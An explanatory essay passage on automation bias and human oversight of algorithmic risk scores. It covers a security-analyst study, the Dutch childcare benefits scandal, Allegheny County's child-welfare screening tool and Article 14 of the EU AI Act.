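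The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Moosmann and colleagues count 22 right decisions that also had a correct explanation, which is 31% of all decisions and 37% of the right ones. The 39% in their abstract is the share of correct explanations among the 57 that analysts gave for right decisions. The results for the individual alarms add up to 23 instead of 22, but this barely changes the percentages.

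The 83% figure is less reliable. Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would have been right 67% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about the Windows connection check. It is treated as a false alarm in the main text but as a true one in a footnote, which explains that the computer involved should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions, or 75%.

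The 31% probably understates what the analysts understood. They had about five minutes per alarm, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The marking was also strict. Writing that the security software had recognised a file as malicious was not enough, since that would be true of any alert from the software.

Still, of the eleven analysts who correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, only one explained that it came from a part of the network with its own firewall rule. Some of the others said that it just felt normal. Such intuition works well for routine false alarms, but traffic from an attacker who imitates routine activity may also feel normal. Confidence did not reliably indicate good performance either, since one of the three weakest analysts was very confident and finished in 18 minutes.

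Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or in the asset database, which records what each device is for. The scheduled scan was the easiest alarm to explain because the database listed the device as a scanner. A factor such as "contacted many ports in a short time" would not have distinguished it from an intruder's scan. This indirectly supports the links to records in the redrawn login display.

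A few analysts in the study gave the name of the alert, such as "Suspected Botnet", as their explanation, or pasted text from the software. If the screen had shown factor contributions, they could have copied those instead, and their answers would have looked more technical without showing any more understanding. Future experiments on breakdowns that mark analysts' justifications should therefore check whether each answer contains anything that was not already on the screen.

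### Dutch childcare benefits

Two public agencies gave their staff supervised risk scores without reasons, with very different results. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score applications for childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Each application's risk score was the sum of its points for several dozen risk factors. Software approved low-scoring applications automatically, while the highest-scoring ones went to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster. The official received no information about why the score was high. Amnesty's description comes from a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

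Because the score was a sum of points, the authorities could have shown an exact breakdown without calculating Shapley values. One line would have shown points for not being a Dutch citizen, and another would probably have shown points for a low income. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the authorities later acknowledged that low incomes had raised the score since at least March 2016. An official who saw these lines might have objected to them, or at least doubted that they were evidence of fraud.

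But the same authorities used nationality in searches they ran themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials who already associated nationality with fraud might have taken the citizenship line as a good reason for suspicion, as the theory of plausible reasons predicts.

The scandal also had causes that a breakdown of the score would not have removed. A family could lose all its benefits over a missing signature, so an official who doubted the score could still find a small mistake and apply the rule. The authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave them an incentive to confirm suspicions. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Amnesty International notes that the model was only one part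 of the scandal, so this number does not measure how many wrong scores officials accepted.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The second agency is the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that the authorities will remove the child from home or receive another report. Some of the highest scores carry a "mandatory" flag, and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop those cases.

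The county later discovered that a fault had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often setting them to zero, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could therefore compare the scores shown on screen with recalculated ones.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with a mandatory flag | 66% |
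| Cases with a flag they should not have had | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers followed wrong flags somewhat less often than flags in general, but still followed more than half of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the caller might have described a serious danger that was missing from the model's data. Workers were much better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score was too high, only at the top of the range did their decisions differ clearly from those on correctly scored cases.

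Workers could correct low scores because they dealt with every call, whatever its score. Analysts who see only alerts do not have that chance.

The workers did pay some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases with a mandatory flag, up from 58% of the cases that would have received one before. Their corrections also seem sensible. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

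The recalculated scores may include information that the county recorded after the call, such as who had harmed the child. An investigation can produce such information, so including it would make the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this affected the scores less than the fault did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also discuss what would have happened if the tool had shown the factors behind its scores. If the screen had listed "earlier reports about this family: 0", a worker who had just read about three earlier reports in the county's records would have noticed the error. Another worker might have trusted the zero and never opened the records. They consider both reactions possible, but their data cannot show which would have been more common.

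Neither agency gave its staff reasons for the scores, so the absence of reasons cannot explain why their results differed so much. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The Dutch officials worked under harsh rules and had to recover money. To isolate the effect of a factor-level breakdown, an agency would have to show it to some staff and not to others, under the same rules and with the same records, which neither agency did.

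### Automation bias in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a rule about automation bias in systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable human overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it.

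The article mentions interpretation tools but does not specifically require factor breakdowns, though these could help people interpret a score. It also sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong outputs. Awareness of automation bias may be a weak protection. The call workers in Allegheny County could correct scores because they had other evidence, which a warning about that bias would not have given them.

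*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the Dutch case, for example, a software provider could have warned officials about automation bias but could not have removed the pressure to recover money.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The Act does not extend this requirement to risk scores.

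The duty to enable awareness of automation bias does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that came into force six days earlier. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the Act's other high-risk systems, including AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, the duty will cover only high-risk systems, so it will not automatically apply to every detector that ranks logins or payments.

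A broader duty on "AI literacy" already applies, but the same amendment weakened it. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.
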